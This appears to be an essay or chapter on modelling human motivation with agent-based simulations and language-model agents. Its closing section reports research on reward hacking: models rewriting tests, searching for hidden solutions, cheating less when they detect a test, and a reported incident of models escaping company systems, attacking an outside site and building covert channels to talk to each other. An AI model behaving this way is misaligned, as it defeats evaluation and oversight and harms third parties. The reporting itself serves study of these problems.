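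Norms can be stored in memory or in weights. A newcomer who has just heard a rule keeps it in memory, where it has an effect only when a search retrieves it. After much repetition, the rule becomes part of the language model's weights, or of the corresponding networks in the brain, and works automatically. Leibo and colleagues use this to explain why people can stand at the right distance in a conversation without being able to say what that distance is. It also explains why an argument rarely changes such a norm, since only further repetition alters the weights.

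Approval and disapproval work differently here from rewards. If a friend tells Alice that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, Alice learns something about how prime ministers should behave, and this may affect how she votes. The remark doesn't punish the prime minister, who never hears it.

### Five facts about norms

Leibo and colleagues want the theory to explain five regularities in how people follow norms.

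| Regularity | Example | Explanation in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Norms depend on context | Loud talk is welcome outdoors and rude in a cinema | The situation and the agent's role are always in the workspace |
| Their content is often arbitrary | People wear black at funerals | Agents reproduce precedents, whatever these happen to be |
| People follow them automatically | People lower their voices indoors | A familiar situation needs only a short completion |
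| They can change quickly | In one experiment, a committed minority of about 25% converted the whole group | Each person who changes sets a precedent for the rest |
| Approval and disapproval uphold them | Smiles, gossip, fines | A norm is defined as behaviour that a convention of approval or disapproval supports |

The theory is strongest in how it handles context. A modeller using utilities would have to write separate terms for behaviour in a cinema, in a library and at a funeral, and more for ushers, librarians and widows. A language model can handle all of these from a description, along with cases the modeller never thought of.

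The theory has less of an advantage on the other four. Game theorists already explain why conventions are arbitrary, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. If everyone drives on the left, nobody gains by driving on the right, and vice versa. SoPrA's habits also account for automatic behaviour. On rapid change, the theory predicts that a new norm will gather momentum, but not that it takes about a quarter of the group to start it. The recycling model described earlier, which adds a norm to a payoff, does produce an exact tipping point once someone has measured its weights. The link between norms and disapproval follows from the definition, as Leibo and colleagues say, so it can't count as a successful prediction.

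### Is pattern completion a simpler theory?

Leibo and colleagues argue that pattern completion explains everything that utility maximisation does, with fewer assumptions, and that Occam's razor therefore favours it. They don't claim that utility maximisation fails to explain behaviour. A theory of rational choice assumes that people maximise something, and its user must also supply a utility function from outside the theory for every situation, whereas pattern completion assumes one mechanism.

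The theory of appropriateness treats preferences as something to explain. Suppose a person prefers rock music at one age and electronic music later. An economist who infers a fixed utility function from the earlier choices will predict the later ones wrongly. In the theory of appropriateness, "I am the kind of person who likes rock" is a conclusion that the agent draws from its memories and the people around it, and it changes when they do.

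In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker offered an answer to this kind of example. They argued that tastes can stay the same while experience changes what people get out of an activity. Someone who has heard a lot of a certain kind of music enjoys it more and so listens to more of it, without a change in their utility function. This keeps the utility-maximising model, but it adds a stock of experience that nobody can observe directly, which is the sort of addition Leibo and colleagues object to.

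Leibo and colleagues' main example of expertise without calculation is the Hadza, a people in Tanzania who hunt with bows. In a 2021 study by Harris and colleagues, expert bow makers didn't know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most participants justified their choices by saying things like "it is the Hadza way". Yet the bows work well enough to provide most of the meat in the Hadza diet. Leibo and colleagues conclude that the makers ask what a master does and then do it, a practice that would be puzzling if they worked from an accurate model of how bows behave.

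This is good evidence against the process reading of utility maximisation, in which people compare the consequences of each design. It is compatible with the as-if reading, because generations of makers may have copied the hunters who brought home the most meat, and the resulting bow would look as if someone had optimised it. It also doesn't favour pattern completion over simpler kinds of imitation, such as that of Consumat's agents. Leibo and colleagues hold that people often invent reasons for their actions afterwards, and "it is the Hadza way" could be such a reason, so the makers' remarks are weaker evidence than they seem.

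A theory that predicts actions with a language model can be made to fit any behaviour, because any action is a likely completion of some prompt. If Alice unexpectedly eats the banana, a modeller can add a memory of Bob's request, just as an economist can add a term to her utility function. Hodgson's complaint applies equally to both theories, and the remedy for both is to fix such details before testing. Once a modeller has fixed the language model, the memories and the questions, the theory gives each action a probability, and observations can prove it wrong.

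Fehr and Schmidt's formula for fairness has two weights, while Gemma 3 27B, the language model in a simulation by Leibo's group, has about 27 billion. Nobody tuned Gemma's weights to fit the behaviour under study, so they are not free parameters in the usual sense. But they encode what people have written about prices, revenge, table manners and economics. The modeller no longer has to specify what agents want, because those assumptions come from the training data.

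Training may also introduce rewards indirectly. Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most powerful AI systems came from imitating human language, not from reinforcement learning. But many newer systems also go through the reinforcement learning described earlier, so an agent built on one completes patterns using weights that a reward has shaped.

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their "society-first" approach starts from a finished culture and explains less about how culture began or how children acquire it. They also observe that a language model trained only on text from 1950 would have different norms about gender and authority from one trained on text from 2025. This could become a test of the theory. If the theory is right, agents built on the older text should behave like people in surveys and experiments from that time, without any help from the modeller. There would be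 no particular reason to expect this result from a theory that merely hid its assumptions, because the agents would have to carry over what they learned from the text to choices that nobody had written about.

Leibo and colleagues say it is "a frequent misunderstanding" that they deny incentives affect people. If an agent's workspace contains the goal of maximising quarterly profits, the language model will suggest what businesses do to raise profits, so the agent will act like a maximiser even though it is following a script.

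A script works well for incentives that people have written about. It is less clear what the agent should do under a new one, such as Yamada's money that loses value over time. A utility function with fixed terms gives an answer, though it may be wrong, while the language model has to extrapolate from stories about inflation and gift vouchers. The theory also doesn't explain how bodily needs arise and grow during the day. Alice eats because the words "Alice is hungry" are in her workspace, but a needs model would have to determine when those words appear and how pressing they become.

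Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were not describing how people "really are", and that a theory "can only be judged by its usefulness". This is close to Friedman and Savage's defence of expected utility, and it protects the theory from the objection that brains are not language models. But it also means that counting assumptions can't show whether the theory is better than its rivals. The theory has to predict or explain things that they get wrong.

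### Status symbols in a simulated market

In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), including Leibo, simulated luxury shopping to study how goods become status symbols. They created 50 agents with life stories set in Los Angeles and cash ranging from about $500 to over $100,000. The agents made choices by answering the three questions of the logic of appropriateness, with an extra component for judging products and prices.

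Each of the five simulated days began with five rounds of trading in food, gadgets, clothes and accessories. The agents then had everyday experiences and went on a first date with a new partner. Each agent was told one thing that the partner was wearing, such as a Rolex watch, and the two talked for 80 turns. The agents stored what they saw and heard in memory, where it could influence the next day's shopping. In a control condition, the agents only traded.

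| Condition | Status goods as a share of purchases | Status goods as a share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| Trading only | 21% | 12% |
| Trading and dates | 35% | 31% |
| Trading and dates, prices fixed | 48% | 45% |
| Invented brands, trading only | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, trading and dates | 29% | 33% |

Dates clearly increased the demand for status goods, even though no one had written a taste for handbags or watches into a utility function. In one run, the price of a Beanie Baby toy rose from $9 to $200 in five days. The most expensive product varied from run to run, as one would expect if agents were copying precedents.

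The agents still responded to prices. When the price of food rose by 1%, they bought about 3% less of it, and they bought nearly 7% less on average when better clothes and accessories rose by the same amount. The exception was the Labubu, a collectable doll, which they bought about 1.5% more of when its price was 1% higher. Economists use the term "Veblen good" for something that people want more as its price rises. The doll became a worldwide craze only after the language model's main training data ended.

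Cross and colleagues fixed prices at their starting level to test whether high prices caused the demand for status goods. Purchases of these goods rose, and the researchers conclude that agents wanted the goods because others had them and not because they were expensive. The experiment shows that the demand did not require rising prices. But a designer handbag was already expensive at its starting price, so owning one could still signal wealth. People who maximise utility also buy more of something when its price is kept from rising.

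The invented brands help to check whether the results depend on the language model's knowledge of Chanel and Rolex. However, they had the same price levels as the real brands, similar descriptions, and names like "Serrurier Juliette Handbag", so a language model could still recognise the style of a luxury product without any training data about the brand. The training data had a more obvious effect in another experiment, where agents chose a colour for their social media banner. Agents with life stories set in Kerala, India, picked green more than 70% of the time before they had any contact with each other, and contact strengthened the preference. Cross and colleagues treat this as a cultural starting point that social influence amplifies, but it also means that much of the convention came from outside the simulation.

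Some behaviour that costs little or no money shifted in the same direction. Agents shared political outrage on social media in 42% of cases if they went on dates and in 29% if they didn't. They chose a large public donation, rather than a small anonymous one or none, in 35% of cases if they went on dates and in 26% if they didn't. In another experiment, Cross and colleagues added "influencers" instructed to mock mainstream luxury and praise either streetwear or vintage goods. Demand rose for whichever style the influencers promoted, but the Chanel handbag kept much of its value.

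An economist would also expect all of these results from agents that maximise utility and enjoy being admired. Such an agent values an expensive watch more if a date will see it, and a donation more if it is public. On the dates in Cross and colleagues' study, agents saw what others owned and others saw what they owned. The two theories predict different behaviour when only one of these happens.

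Suppose agents on a video call could see their partners but not be seen. An agent that buys watches to be admired would have no reason to buy one, while an agent that copies precedents would still want one because it would keep seeing people like itself wearing them. If the agents could instead be seen but not see their partners, the first would buy a watch and the second would have little to copy. Researchers could run the same experiment with people.

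An economist could explain a purchase made with the camera off by assuming a taste for owning what others own. A fair test would require the economist to fix the strength of that taste, and Leibo and colleagues to choose the language model, questions and memories, before anyone buys anything.

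## Tests of rival decision rules on the same data

Researchers can also compare theories of motivation without running a new experiment. They take existing data on how people behaved in one setting, simulate that setting, and change only the agents' decision rule. If one version fits the data much better than the others, its rule gains support. But often several rules fit about equally well, and the results can depend as much on how a modeller programs a theory as on the theory itself.

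### Sharing an irrigation canal

Farmers who share a canal need each other's help to maintain it, but those upstream get the water first. *Effect of communication in irrigation games* describes a laboratory version of this problem. Groups of five people played for money over ten rounds, deciding how much to invest in the canal and how much water to take. Limited communication led to more inequality than free communication.

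Baggio and Janssen (2013), in *Comparing agent-based models on experimental data of irrigation games*, tested seven models on data from 80 people in 16 groups. The three simplest had no adjustable parameters and used agents that were all random, all selfish or all altruistic. The more complex models added different types of agents, learning or concern for other people's payoffs. The most comprehensive of these did almost as well as a model the researchers had built specially for this dataset. But a simple mixture of random, selfish and altruistic agents was only slightly worse than the best models.

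In *Using Agent-Based Models to Compare Behavioral Theories on Experimental Data*, Janssen and Baggio (2017) used data from 44 groups to test which theory best explained the effects of communication. The candidates included conditional cooperation, in which people contribute if others do, and theories in which people care about others' payoffs. No theory clearly outperformed the rest.

Such ties may arise because different motives can produce the same average. If five conditional cooperators invest 5 tokens each, the group's average is 5. The average is also 5 if two altruists invest 10 each, two selfish players invest nothing, and a random player happens to invest 5. To tell these groups apart, a researcher has to look at the spread of investments within each group, or follow each person from round to round.

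### Measuring fit, and fitting too well

The ranking of models also depends on how the researcher measures fit. A common measure is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predictions and data. Suppose a group's average investment falls from 6 to 5 to 4 over three rounds. Model A predicts 5 every time, so its gaps are 1, 0 and 1, and its error is 0.67. Model B predicts 7, 6 and 5, so every gap is 1 and its error is 1. Model A has the smaller error, but only model B reproduces the decline. A researcher who wants to know whether cooperation will collapse should prefer model B.

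Miranda, Garibay and Baggio (2023), in *Evolutionary Model Discovery of Human Behavioral Factors Driving Decision-Making in Irrigation Experiments*, had an algorithm write the rules. Gunaratne, Garibay and Dang (2018), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, had used the same method to study the ancestral Pueblo, arguing that adjusting a model's parameters is not enough to find out which causes matter. The method relies on genetic programming, which works roughly like this:

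1. The researcher supplies building blocks for a rule, such as an agent's income and what others invested.
2. The algorithm combines them at random into many rules and runs the simulation with each.
3. It keeps the rules that fit the data best, then recombines and alters them to create the next generation.
4. After many generations, the researcher examines which building blocks the best rules have in common.

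Miranda and colleagues evolved only the rule for how much to invest in the canal. The algorithm found many different models that fitted the data more accurately and robustly than the hand-built ones. The best models typically contained an extra random element, and they tended to include concern for others and agents' perception of their relative income.

A search through many rules can also find some that fit by luck. If 1,000 rules were no better than coin tosses at predicting whether a group will invest more or less than usual, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right about all ten groups in a sample, and there would be a 62% chance that at least one was. On ten new groups, that rule would get only about five right. To guard against this overfitting, researchers fit a rule to some of the groups and test it on the rest.

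A factor that keeps appearing in independently evolved rules is better evidence than the close fit of any one rule. The random element is harder to interpret because it could stand for mistakes, whims or any motive missing from the building blocks.

Fitting models to data sometimes favours maximisation over some of its alternatives. Magliocca, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing behavioral richness and managing structural uncertainty in social-ecological system agent-based models*, describe a 2021 study in which Sanga and colleagues simulated how farmers in northern India adapt their farming. They tested four decision rules, which were utility maximisation, satisficing, social norms and random choice. For each rule, they applied it to every farmer, ran the model 500 times, and compared the number of farmers who adopted each strategy with the real number. Only utility maximisation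 and random choice passed this test.

Magliocca and colleagues object that giving every farmer the same rule leaves out the effects that different kinds of farmers have on each other. For example, if all farmers follow a norm of waiting until most of their neighbours have adopted a new crop, nobody ever plants it. But if a few maximisers plant it first, the norm could account for most of the later adoptions. A test with one rule at a time would reject the norm even if most real farmers followed it.

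Magliocca and colleagues modelled farmers who follow different decision rules within the same population. Populations with a single rule changed unrealistically fast or hardly at all, while mixed populations were consistently more accurate. But the researchers had no suitable data on individual farmers, so they borrowed a technique from the earth sciences that tests a model against simulated observations. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about real farmers than Sanga and colleagues' comparison with actual adoptions.

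### One theory in three programs

Modellers who agree on a theory can program it differently. Muelder and Filatova (2018), in *One Theory*, simulated 5,800 homeowners in the Dutch municipality of Dalfsen deciding whether to install solar panels. They programmed the theory of planned behaviour in three ways, which vary in how they treat a household's sense of control. They wrote one version themselves and adapted the others from earlier models by Schwarz and Ernst and by Rai and Robinson. All three used the same data and ran for 30 half-year steps.

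| Version | Role of the sense of control | A household installs panels if | Final adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muelder and Filatova | A check on income, partly random, before the household considers panels | They score higher than having no panels | 91% |
| Adapted from Schwarz and Ernst | Part of the score | They score higher than having no panels | 75% |
| Adapted from Rai and Robinson | A comparison of income with payback, before the household considers panels | They score above a fixed threshold | 58% |

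The first and third versions use the same formula for the score, a weighted sum of four factors. The equations in this example are Muelder and Filatova's, but the numbers are invented.

| Factor | How the model calculates it | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | (lifetime − payback period) / lifetime = (25 − 10) / 25 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Environment | e^d / (1 + e^d), where d is the household's CO₂ saving minus the average; here d = 0 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
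| Social contacts | Share of contacts with panels, here one of three | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Comfort | A random number from −1 to 1; this household slightly dislikes the look | −0.20 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

The panels score 0.44. Suppose the household's income score is 0.7. This has to exceed a random number, say 0.4, in the first version and the payback score of 0.6 in the third, so the household passes both checks. If having no panels scores 0.30, the household installs them under the maximising rule. Under the threshold rule, a form of satisficing, it doesn't install them if the threshold is 0.50. Once a second contact has panels, the panels' score rises to just over 0.50 and the household installs them under either rule.

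The income checks also differ, so the gap between 91% and 58% does not isolate the effect of maximising. When Muelder and Filatova raised the barrier setting in the third version from 0 to 0.2, adoption fell from 77% to 2%. In the second version, raising the weight on the sense of control from 0 to 0.6 did not change adoption, although the sense of control is one of the theory's main components.

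The three versions can also lead to different policy advice. Muelder and Filatova added random errors to the payback estimates of households that had not received information from an installer. Adoption stayed at 91% in the first version and rose from 75% to 77% in the second. In the third, it rose from 58% to 98%, which suggests that a government campaign to give people accurate information would discourage them from buying panels.

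Muelder and Filatova attribute the jump to households that overestimate the benefits. The way the program draws the errors may also contribute. A household with accurate information that fails the income check will keep failing it, but a household whose error changes at every step gets up to 30 chances to pass. If it has a 10% chance each time, it has a 96% chance of passing at least once in 30 tries. The effect of a programming choice could therefore be mistaken for an effect of inaccurate information. Muelder and Filatova did not aim to identify the correct version, and they don't compare the versions with actual adoption in Dalfsen.

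*The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) shows that the results of Schelling's segregation model also depend on how modellers define utility. Suppose households want at least 80% of their neighbours to belong to their own group, and a household with 40% finds a vacant home with 60%. If the program treats every home below 80% as equally unsatisfactory, the household has no reason to move, and the town can stay mixed even though everyone strongly prefers their own group. If the program counts 60% as better than 40%, households can move towards what they want in stages, and the town segregates. A modeller could describe the agents as utility maximisers in both cases.

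A comparison of "maximisers" with other agents may also change several things at once. In *Empirical behavioural heterogeneity shapes the dynamics of an agent-based land use model* (2026), forest owners called Maximisers ignore their neighbours and have a negative attitude to the environment, while those called Social Satisfiers give a lot of weight to what their neighbours do and have a neutral attitude. If the two groups manage their forests differently, any of these differences could be the reason.

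*Search Heuristics Under Multiple Objectives* (2026) isolates the decision rule better. Its simulated firms all search for strategies in the same way, by comparing their current one with similar ones, but each firm judges the results by one of five rules. For example, some maximise financial performance, while others also require their social performance to reach a set level.

### Two models of organic wine buyers

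In 2021, Firouzeh Taghikhah and colleagues compared two versions of ORVin, a simulation of 1,003 consumers in Sydney who choose between organic and conventional wine. In both versions, agents form an intention at home based on their attitudes, the price and other people's choices. In the shop, they may change their minds because of habit, enjoyment, price or the behaviour of other shoppers. The theory-driven version takes its rules from psychological theories and sets many of the agents' characteristics at random. The survey-driven version uses the answers of 1,003 real consumers and changes some equations to fit them.

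| | Survey | Theory-driven version | Survey-driven version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who intend to buy organic wine | 79–83% | 40% | Fitted to the survey |
| Share who mostly buy organic wine | 18–22% | 18–20% | Fitted to the survey |
| Individual intentions predicted correctly | | 42% | 84% |
| Individual purchases predicted correctly | | 76% | 73% |

The theory-driven version predicts the share of organic buyers well, even though it puts the share who intend to buy organic wine at half the real figure. Another error, about how intentions lead to purchases, must cancel out the error about intentions. A modeller who checked only the share of buyers would have missed both errors.

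Both versions also predict individual purchases less accurately than a model that predicts conventional wine for everyone. Only about a fifth of the respondents mostly buy organic wine, so that model would be right about 80% of the time. Both versions do better than picking a fifth of the consumers at random as the organic buyers, which would be right about 68% of the time.

With either version, a government would choose a higher tax on conventional wine over an information campaign, and both policies over either alone. Raising the tax from 29% to 50% increased the share of organic buyers by about 20 percentage points in both versions. The campaign added about 10 points in the survey-driven version and 6 in the theory-driven one. The two policies together added about 35 and 40 points respectively, more than the sum of their separate effects.

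But the two versions explain organic wine purchases differently. Enjoyment has the largest weight among the shopping goals in the theory-driven version, while price and convenience do in the survey-driven one. This difference would matter for a policy that the researchers did not simulate, such as free tastings. The survey-driven version was also more sensitive to changes in the weights. Increasing the weight on enjoyment by 20% tripled the number of organic buyers in that version and raised it by 50% in the theory-driven one.

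The versions agree on policy, which is modest evidence that the advice is correct. They share much of their structure, so they could all be wrong in the same way, and the researchers had no data from a real tax increase or campaign to test the versions against.

### Traders who bid at random

In some markets, the rules of trading account for much of what economists usually attribute to people's motives. In a double auction, which most stock exchanges use, buyers and sellers can both name prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. In double-auction experiments that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962, people who knew only their own values or costs soon reached prices close to those predicted by economic theory. Economists measure a market's efficiency by the share of the possible gains from trade that it achieves.

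In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs that made random bids and offers. The programs did not seek profit, learn or remember. When Gode and Sunder barred them from trading at a loss, the market's efficiency rose to nearly 100%. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) describes this as virtually indistinguishable from the efficiency of markets with human traders.

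A small market shows how this is possible. Three buyers value a good at €10, €6 and €3, and three sellers can supply it at a cost of €2, €5 and €9. The total gain is highest, at (10 + 6) − (2 + 5) = €9, if the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. Who trades with whom among these four doesn't affect the total, and neither does the price, which only divides the gain between buyer and seller. The market therefore achieves the highest gain whenever these four trade and the third buyer and third seller do not.

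If traders ignore their values and costs, everyone may end up trading. The total gain is then (10 + 6 + 3) − (2 + 5 + 9) = €3, for an efficiency of 33%. If traders can't trade at a loss, the third buyer can trade only with the first seller, at a price between €2 and €3. Suppose buyers choose bids at random between zero and their value, and sellers choose offers between their cost and €12. The third buyer's bid will be high enough to accept the first seller's offer only one time in 60, compared with about one time in three for the first buyer's bid. Only the highest bid remains open, and the other buyers are likely to outbid the third.

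In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, Gode and Sunder (1997) attribute the high efficiency to the rules of the market, provided that traders follow them. But refusing to trade at a loss can also be seen as a motive of the traders. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a market can be efficient without profit maximisers more strongly than the claim that motives don't matter at all.

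*Time Matters* (2021) reports that Dave Cliff showed that random traders are less efficient than people when supply and demand are asymmetric, for example when all sellers have the same cost. Cliff's own programs, which adjust their profit margins as they trade, behaved like people in all of Smith's original markets. Efficiency also depends on whether traders can keep drawing new random prices until they find a partner, a condition that LiCalzi et al. study.

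The result also depends on what the researcher measures. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* notes that profits were spread less well among random traders than among people, as measured by profit dispersion. A modeller could therefore use random traders to estimate the total gains from a market, but not to study who gets them.

Models with random traders sometimes predict prices better than the standard theory. In theory, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price should have no effect, since nobody needs to trade at a price that high, but in laboratory experiments it does have an effect. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, found that a model with random traders accounts for many, but not all, of the discrepancies between the theory and the experiments. In the small market above, the equilibrium price is between €5 and €6, but random traders will sometimes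 agree on €8. A ceiling of €7 rules out those trades and so lowers the average price.

### Changing the market instead of the trader

Researchers can also keep the traders the same and change the rules of the market. Chupilkin (2026) did this with language models in *Artificial Institutions*. Four buyers and four sellers kept the same values, costs and instructions about payoffs across five kinds of market. In a call market, everyone submits a price in secret and a fixed rule matches the highest bids with the lowest offers. In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each names one price.

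| Market | Average efficiency, four models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Double auction | 71.5% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

The averages show that market rules can have a large effect even when the agents and their payoffs stay the same. The result also depends on the model, since the double auction was Claude's best market and Gemini's worst. Both models had the same payoffs, so the difference must come from how each model acted on them.

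Trying to maximise profit can make a market less efficient. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Smith's double auctions with language models instructed to maximise their profit. Depending on the round, GPT-5.4 achieved only 36–67% of the possible gains, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini achieved 79–91%. The GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers by one cent and often ran out of time before they could trade. Gode and Sunder's random traders did not have this problem because they never held out for a better price. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more time might have led to more trades, but slow trading is also a drawback.

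The trader also matters when the value of a good depends on what other people will pay for it later. In the asset markets of *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models typically traded near an asset's fundamental value, whereas people produced booms and busts. A buyer in Smith's market has a fixed value for the good and no reason to speculate. But someone who buys a share to resell it has to predict how other traders will behave, and can't do so from the market's rules alone.

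Differences between traders may also be temporary. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) compared three kinds of bidders in the same auction, in which neighbours trade electricity: language models, programs that learn by trial and error, and programs that bid at random. The language models traded more and made larger gains early on, while the learning programs took the equivalent of about 40 days to find good prices. A test of only the final rounds would miss much of that difference.

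Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, concludes from simulations with simple agents that traders' intelligence affects some market outcomes but has little effect on others. A modeller can check which kind of outcome a simulation produces by rerunning it with random agents under the same budgets and rules. If the result hardly changes, it is not evidence for any particular motive, however realistic the original agents were.

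### Why a more realistic rule may not predict better

Realistic rules usually have more parameters, which the modeller has to estimate from limited data. Suppose people respond to a drought by investing 6 tokens in their canal. A crude rule always predicts 5, so its squared error is 1. A realistic rule is right on average, but with data from only a few groups its predictions typically miss by 1.5 tokens in either direction, for a squared error of 2.25. The crude rule predicts better, although it is wrong about how people choose. With four times as many groups, the realistic rule's typical miss would halve to 0.75 tokens and its squared error would fall to 0.56, so it would predict better than the crude rule.

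This is one reason a simple mixture of agents could almost match the best models of the irrigation game. It also means that a tie is not evidence that two theories are equally true. There may be too little data to estimate the better theory's parameters, or the researcher may have measured an outcome for which both theories make the same prediction.

A poor fit is also hard to interpret. If the threshold version of the solar panel model had failed to match real adoption, the cause could have been the theory of planned behaviour, the threshold or the income check. Before rejecting the theory, a modeller would have to try other reasonable ways of programming it, because failure in all of them would be much stronger evidence against it than failure in one.

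A new experiment can separate theories that fit the existing data equally well. For example, a conditional cooperator and someone who cares about relative income might both invest less after an upstream player takes most of the water and stops investing. An experimenter could show players what others invest but hide what they earn. The conditional cooperator would still have all the information they need, but the player who cares about relative income would have to guess what others earn. If hiding earnings changed people's investments, that would count against pure conditional cooperation.

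## What happens when learning agents maximise a score

The decision rules in those comparisons came from modellers, or from a search for rules that fit past behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a score, and training finds behaviour that raises it. This works very well when a program can check success and the agent can't easily pass the check without succeeding.

DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this kind of training, without worked solutions, raised one model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of a university programming contest, one more than the best human team. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours.

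METR's estimate counts every detected attempt to cheat as a failure. In one such attempt, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting these attempts as successes would raise the estimate to more than 270 hours, and leaving them out would give 71 hours with a huge margin of error. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

### When the score and the goal come apart

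Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score without achieving the goal the score stands for. The early examples came from simple games and simulations. One agent drove a boat in circles to collect power-ups instead of finishing a race. Another held a claw in front of a ball, so that the person judging it thought it had grasped the ball. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) contrasts these agents, which found their tricks more or less by accident, with recent language models that write out their plans for fooling the grader.

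More optimisation can improve results at first and then make them worse. Suppose a company has a model generate several answers and uses the one with the highest score. In 99% of answers, the model does the task as intended, the quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the score equals the quality. The other 1% are worthless but score 11 because they exploit a bug in the scoring program.

| Answers compared | Average score of the chosen answer | Average quality |
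|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 0.0 |

With ten answers, the company usually gets a very good honest one. With 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer exploits the bug, in which case the company will choose it. The score keeps rising, so anyone who watches only the score will see steady progress. Training carries the same risk, because it also tries many behaviours and strengthens the ones that score highest.

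Researchers can rarely measure the true goal as easily as the score. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where both are easy to measure. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as using 3, 5 and 7 to make 26 (3 × 7 + 5). It can edit both the problem file and the test file. The training reward is 1 if the test passes. A second reward, which is never used in training, is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem. A run counts as hacking if it earns the first reward but not the second.

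Khalifa and colleagues found that only two of eight small models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, while the others got better at the arithmetic. They then took models that had not hacked and first trained them on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. After reinforcement learning, one model hacked in over 96% of the final problems. As hacking spread, the true reward levelled off or fell, so cheating displaced a skill the models already had. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, still hardly ever hacked, and the reason is unknown.

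The two kinds of hacking model also used different methods. Those that had seen the tainted solutions rewrote the test so that it always passed, while those that discovered hacking by themselves changed the target to a number they could reach, such as 15 (3 + 5 + 7) in the example above.

### How often language models cheat

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating by making the tests in existing programming tasks contradict the instructions. For instance, if a function should return 4, an altered test might require 5. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were wrong, so a model could pass only by cheating. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong, and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value,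 it cheated only 2.9% of the time.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones (short problems) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| An option to report a faulty task and stop (software projects) | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to report a faulty task and stop (software projects) | o3 | 49% | 12% |

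Simply forbidding cheating has much less effect. Rogero reproduces results from a 2025 METR experiment in which a model hacked in 80% of attempts both with the original prompt and when asked not to cheat. When asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it hacked in 95%. The strict instructions in *ImpossibleBench* also told the model what to do if it could not succeed honestly, which may be why they worked better. But the option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so it is not a general solution.

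Models also cheat on tasks they could in principle solve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking challenges with rules about which systems they may attack. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested broke the rules in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

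*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave coding models 20 difficult repairs to large open-source programs, after removing the solutions from the environment. Nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments where a search would have found the answer. This is plausible, but Gui observed only the finished models. The study also counts some fairly ordinary actions as searching, such as listing the installed software, so it may overstate the problem.

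Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend. In *EvilGenie* (2025), another test with programming tasks, the rate of cheating fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, though the models may just be cheating on harder tasks instead.

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the company Gray Swan published a test with 25 scenarios, each run five times. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Developers can therefore greatly reduce cheating, at least in tests.

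A low rate of cheating in a test may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

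Some cheating has had victims outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the company's systems and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and test data, apparently to find answers to a test. Rogero reports that by then the models had been exploiting an internal software system for over two months, at first to pass messages to each other. OpenAI noticed this when the system crashed, fixed the flaws and continued the training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate.

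### Why staying switched on helps with many goals

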